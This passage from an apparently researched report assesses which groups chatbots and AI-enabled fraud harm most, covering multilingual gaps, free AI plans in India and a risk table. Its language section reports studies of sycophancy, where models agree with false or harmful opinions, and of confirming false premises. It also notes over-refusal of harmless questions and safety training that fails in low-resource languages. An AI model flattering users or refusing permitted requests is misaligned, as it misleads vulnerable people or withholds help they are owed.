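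These young users are not necessarily skilled. Only about three in ten adults under 30 are very or extremely confident in using a chatbot, and confidence is a poor measure of ability. *The Decision to Verify* found that trusting the chatbot helped participants when it was right but made them less likely to find the correct answer when it was wrong. Heavy use could make people less careful, because someone who gets good answers every day has reason to trust the next one. This is a guess, since the study did not follow people over time.

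### Chatbots that come to the user

Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries and found that 59% of those aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. ChatGPT accounted for most of that difference, while use of Copilot and Meta AI hardly varied with age. Meta AI's use probably varies so little because Meta has built it into Messenger and WhatsApp, which people of all ages already use, whereas people have to seek out ChatGPT.

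If companies keep adding assistants to everyday apps, the harm from chatbots will spread to older and less skilled people. Surveys may already undercount these groups' chatbot use, because people may not know that the assistant in a messaging app is a chatbot. Six in ten American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which they get without asking.

In India, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, instead began giving people free access to paid plans in the second half of 2025, two of them through phone companies, according to BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians* (2025). The terms below come from BestMediaInfo's *Why Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT are free in India* (2025).

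| Offer | Who could get it | Free period |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | All of Airtel's roughly 360 million customers | 12 months |
| Google's AI Pro plan | Reliance Jio customers on certain unlimited 5G plans | 18 months |
| ChatGPT Go | Anyone eligible in India who signed up from 4 November 2025 | 12 months |

The offers brought in many users. India's share of Perplexity's daily users rose from 7% to more than a third in a year, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity Premium Plans Go Free In India*. But many use it only occasionally, since about 20% of Perplexity's monthly users in India opened the app on a given day, compared with 46% for ChatGPT.

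Like Facebook in Myanmar, chatbots in India became nearly free before people had learned their weaknesses, but Indians can choose between several chatbots and check answers elsewhere online. The offers also reach relatively few complete beginners, because a 5G plan needs a fairly modern phone and customers had to claim Perplexity's offer through Airtel's app. The people most affected are probably experienced phone users who are new to AI. They got strong models for free, but the first free Perplexity and ChatGPT subscriptions have now run out, and anyone who doesn't pay may have to use a weaker model.

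People in richer countries still use AI more. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, and that the gap was widening. These figures are rough because Microsoft calculates them from activity on its own products, adjusted for how many people use phones and other systems. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts the United States at 31.3%, well below the 49% who told Pew that they use chatbots.

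Growth in chatbot use may be shifting to different regions, at least for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* (2026) reports that the share of people who get news from chatbots each week rose from 7% to 10%, mostly because of growth in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Many of these new users speak languages in which AI works less well.

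### Weaker answers in some languages

The best models now do almost as well in many languages as in English, at least on test questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives the scores of four of the company's models in each language as a percentage of their English scores. In Hindi, the scores range from 96.6% to 99.4%. In Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa, they range from 87.0% for the weakest model to 98.5% for the best, so the language gap is largest for people who can only get a weaker model.

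Questions about local events are harder for chatbots. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news in six languages. The chatbots answered 79% correctly in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages, so they made about twice as many mistakes in Hindi. They wrote fluent Hindi but looked up the wrong sources, citing English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Search engines index the BBC well, so chatbots would probably do worse on questions about news from a small local paper.

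The same study found a weakness that affects speakers of every language. When a question contained a subtle false assumption, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, depending on the model. Someone who has heard a false rumour might well ask a chatbot for details rather than whether it is true, and the chatbot could then confirm it. People who are worse at judging what they hear are more likely to ask in this way.

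Switching to English doesn't fully solve the problem for people who write it poorly. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for help with writing, rewrote them at different levels of fluency, and gave them to 34 AI models that anyone can download. The models imitated weak vocabulary and organisation, though not spelling mistakes, and their answers to the least fluent requests were substantially worse. These requests are more realistic than the invented user descriptions in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, but they cover only writing tasks.

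A chatbot's mistakes matter most when people have nobody else to ask. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) found that 62.1% of a chatbot's answers to questions in Nepali were accurate and 13.8% were inaccurate. Those figures alone don't show whether people asking in English would have got better answers.

Safety training is harder to assess in smaller languages because companies publish less about it. Anthropic tested the knowledge of its model Claude Fable 5.1 in 42 languages and found an average accuracy of 94.0%. But it tested the model's handling of harmful requests in only seven (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian) and published one combined result, which doesn't show whether the safeguards work for Burmese or Swahili speakers.

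Independent tests suggest that safeguards are often weaker in languages that are rare in a model's training data. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily six models agree with a user's opinion, even a false or harmful one. For each opinion, the researchers wrote one reply that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, then checked which the model gave a higher probability. The models favored the agreeing reply 21% to 37% of the time in widely used languages, and 35% to 57% of the time in five languages that barely appear in their training data, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. The gap was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones.

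A model like this would be a poor adviser for someone who has already half decided to trust a fraudster. But the test did not involve real conversations, and all six models were fairly small. Shah and colleagues reply that small models suit places with poor internet connections because they can run on people's own devices. That is reasonable for some users, but the Indians with free subscriptions were getting much stronger models.

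Two of the models showed almost no gap for languages such as Hindi and Tamil, which their developers had specifically prepared them for. The weakness therefore results from what companies choose to train on, and they could fix it. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 languages spoken in India, with over 1.2 billion speakers, and found that safety behaviour often changed when the same request was made in a different language. Some models refused harmless questions, while others gave unsafe answers. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that safety training in English carried over poorly to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

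### Five groups compared

The table below uses the expected loss formula to rate five groups relative to the average internet user. "Extrapolated" marks a rating based on reasoning or a related case, not on data about that group.

| Group | Factor | Rating | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people with savings and little device experience | Exposure | Average | They encounter less online fraud, but phone scams reach them | Medium |
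| | Susceptibility | Above average | Infrequent internet users were more likely to lose money once they encountered online fraud | Medium |
| | Loss relative to wealth | Average | Their losses are the largest, but so are their savings | Low |
| | Chance of recovery | Depends on country | British banks returned 61% of losses in 2025, while the FBI froze about 3% of American losses in 2024 | Medium |
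| People with cognitive impairment | Exposure | Unknown | None found for this group | – |
| | Susceptibility | High | Lower cognition went with higher susceptibility in one study; Wongbandue's case | Medium |
| | Loss relative to wealth | High | They may pay repeatedly before anyone notices | Low, extrapolated |
| | Chance of recovery | Below average | They may not realise that they should report a loss | Low, extrapolated |
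| First-time internet users in poorer countries | Exposure | Below average, rising | They use fewer services, but reported cyber fraud in India rose tenfold in four years | Low |
| | Susceptibility | High | Collect requests in India, overcharging in Ghana | Medium |
| | Loss relative to wealth | High | They have few savings, so small losses matter | Low, extrapolated |
| | Chance of recovery | Low | Few countries require refunds; India's rule for small losses starts in 2027 | Medium |
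| Speakers of poorly served languages | Exposure | Below average, rising | Gangs already use AI to translate into widely spoken languages | Low, extrapolated |
| | Susceptibility | Above average | Chatbots make more mistakes and agree more readily | Low to medium |
| | Loss relative to wealth | Unknown | None found for this group | – |
| | Chance of recovery | Below average | Facebook long had no Burmese tool for reporting posts | Low, extrapolated |
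| Young heavy users | Exposure | High | 66% of Americans under 30 use chatbots, and young people encounter more online fraud | High |
| | Susceptibility | Average | They did about as well as older people at spotting scam emails and voice clones | Medium |
| | Loss relative to wealth | Average | They lose small sums but have few savings | Low |
| | Chance of recovery | Average for money | Refund rules cover them, but a refund can't undo bad advice or dependence on a chatbot | Low, extrapolated |

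Almost all the evidence on financial losses comes from fraud in general, so these ratings also assume that AI won't greatly change who loses how much. The FBI's figures on complaints that mention AI are consistent with this assumption for age, but they leave out victims who never realised AI was involved.

Older people with savings will probably lose the most money. They already account for the largest reported losses in the United States, and cheap AI conversations would let fraudsters spend more time on them. Their inexperience with devices may matter less than their savings, since many of the largest losses come from investment scams that require some technical skill from the victim.

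People with cognitive impairment may face the highest risk per person. The evidence is weakest for this group, and the correlation between cognition and susceptibility was modest. But several safeguards that protect other people don't work well for them. They may forget a lesson, misread a warning or reject a relative's advice, as Wongbandue did. A bank that delays a payment, or a company that stops its chatbots from claiming to be real, would help them more.

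First-time users can lose less money than wealthier people but a larger share of their savings. Suppose a pensioner loses $900 of her $90,000 in savings and a market trader who is new to the internet loses $40 of his $100. The pensioner has lost over 22 times as much money, but this is only 1% of her savings, compared with 40% of the trader's. His loss would barely show in reports that total losses in dollars or rupees, even though he may have to borrow to buy next week's stock.

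AI changes the situation more for speakers of poorly served languages than for the other groups, because few fraudsters can write those languages and translation could remove that protection. So far there is evidence of this only for widely spoken languages, and its spread to smaller ones is a guess. Scam messages in Twi would have to be fluent, and the weaknesses that make chatbots less reliable in smaller languages may also slow fraudsters down.

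Young people who use chatbots heavily will probably be the largest group that chatbots mislead, but most of them will lose little or no money. The main danger for them is misleading advice on health, relationships or politics, and the formula can't add the harm from that advice to financial losses. Which group suffers most therefore depends on whether we count people, money, share of savings, or non-financial harm.

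The groups also overlap. Suppose inexperience doubles someone's chance of falling for a scam, and a chatbot that wrongly reassures them in their own language raises it by half. If the two effects are independent, a person exposed to both is three times as likely to fall for the scam as someone exposed to neither. An average for either group would not show this combined risk.

### What AI defences could change

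AI can also protect people. A phone can answer a call from an unknown number, ask who is speaking and decide whether to ring. Other software can warn the user when a conversation or message resembles a scam. People who are worst at recognising scams could benefit most from these tools, but only if they have them.

Protecting some people could make those without protection worse off. Suppose fraudsters can make 1,000 calls a day, split evenly between two groups, and one group gets a filter that blocks 80% of them. Only 100 calls reach that group instead of 500. If the fraudsters notice and redirect the 400 blocked calls, the group without the filter gets 900 calls instead of 500, and the total that gets through doesn't change. This happens only if the number of calls is limited. If AI makes calls almost free, fraudsters will already be calling everyone, and protecting one group won't push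 calls onto the other.

How well people are protected could depend on their language. The closest evidence comes from "guard models", which screen what people write to a chatbot and what it replies. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that some now cover as many as 119 languages, but that much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated from English. The review also cites a test in 28 languages in which AI models struggled to recognise subtle harm that depends on context. A scam detector trained this way may recognise a translated American script but miss a local one, such as a "digital arrest". That is an extrapolation, because guard models look for harmful content in general, not for fraud.

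A chatbot could help protect someone who has nobody to ask about a suspicious message. But the people who need this most are unlikely to use it soon. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 30% have heard nothing about chatbots, and about seven in ten of all non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that they are unlikely to start within a year. The advice would also help little if the model tends to agree with whatever the user already believes.

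Where a defence runs therefore matters as much as how sophisticated it is. A filter in an expensive phone helps people who can afford the phone and find the setting. A phone network could screen calls to every customer, including Kenyans with basic phones and older people who never change a setting. Banks can also look for unusual payments in any account, which depends much less on the language the fraudster used.
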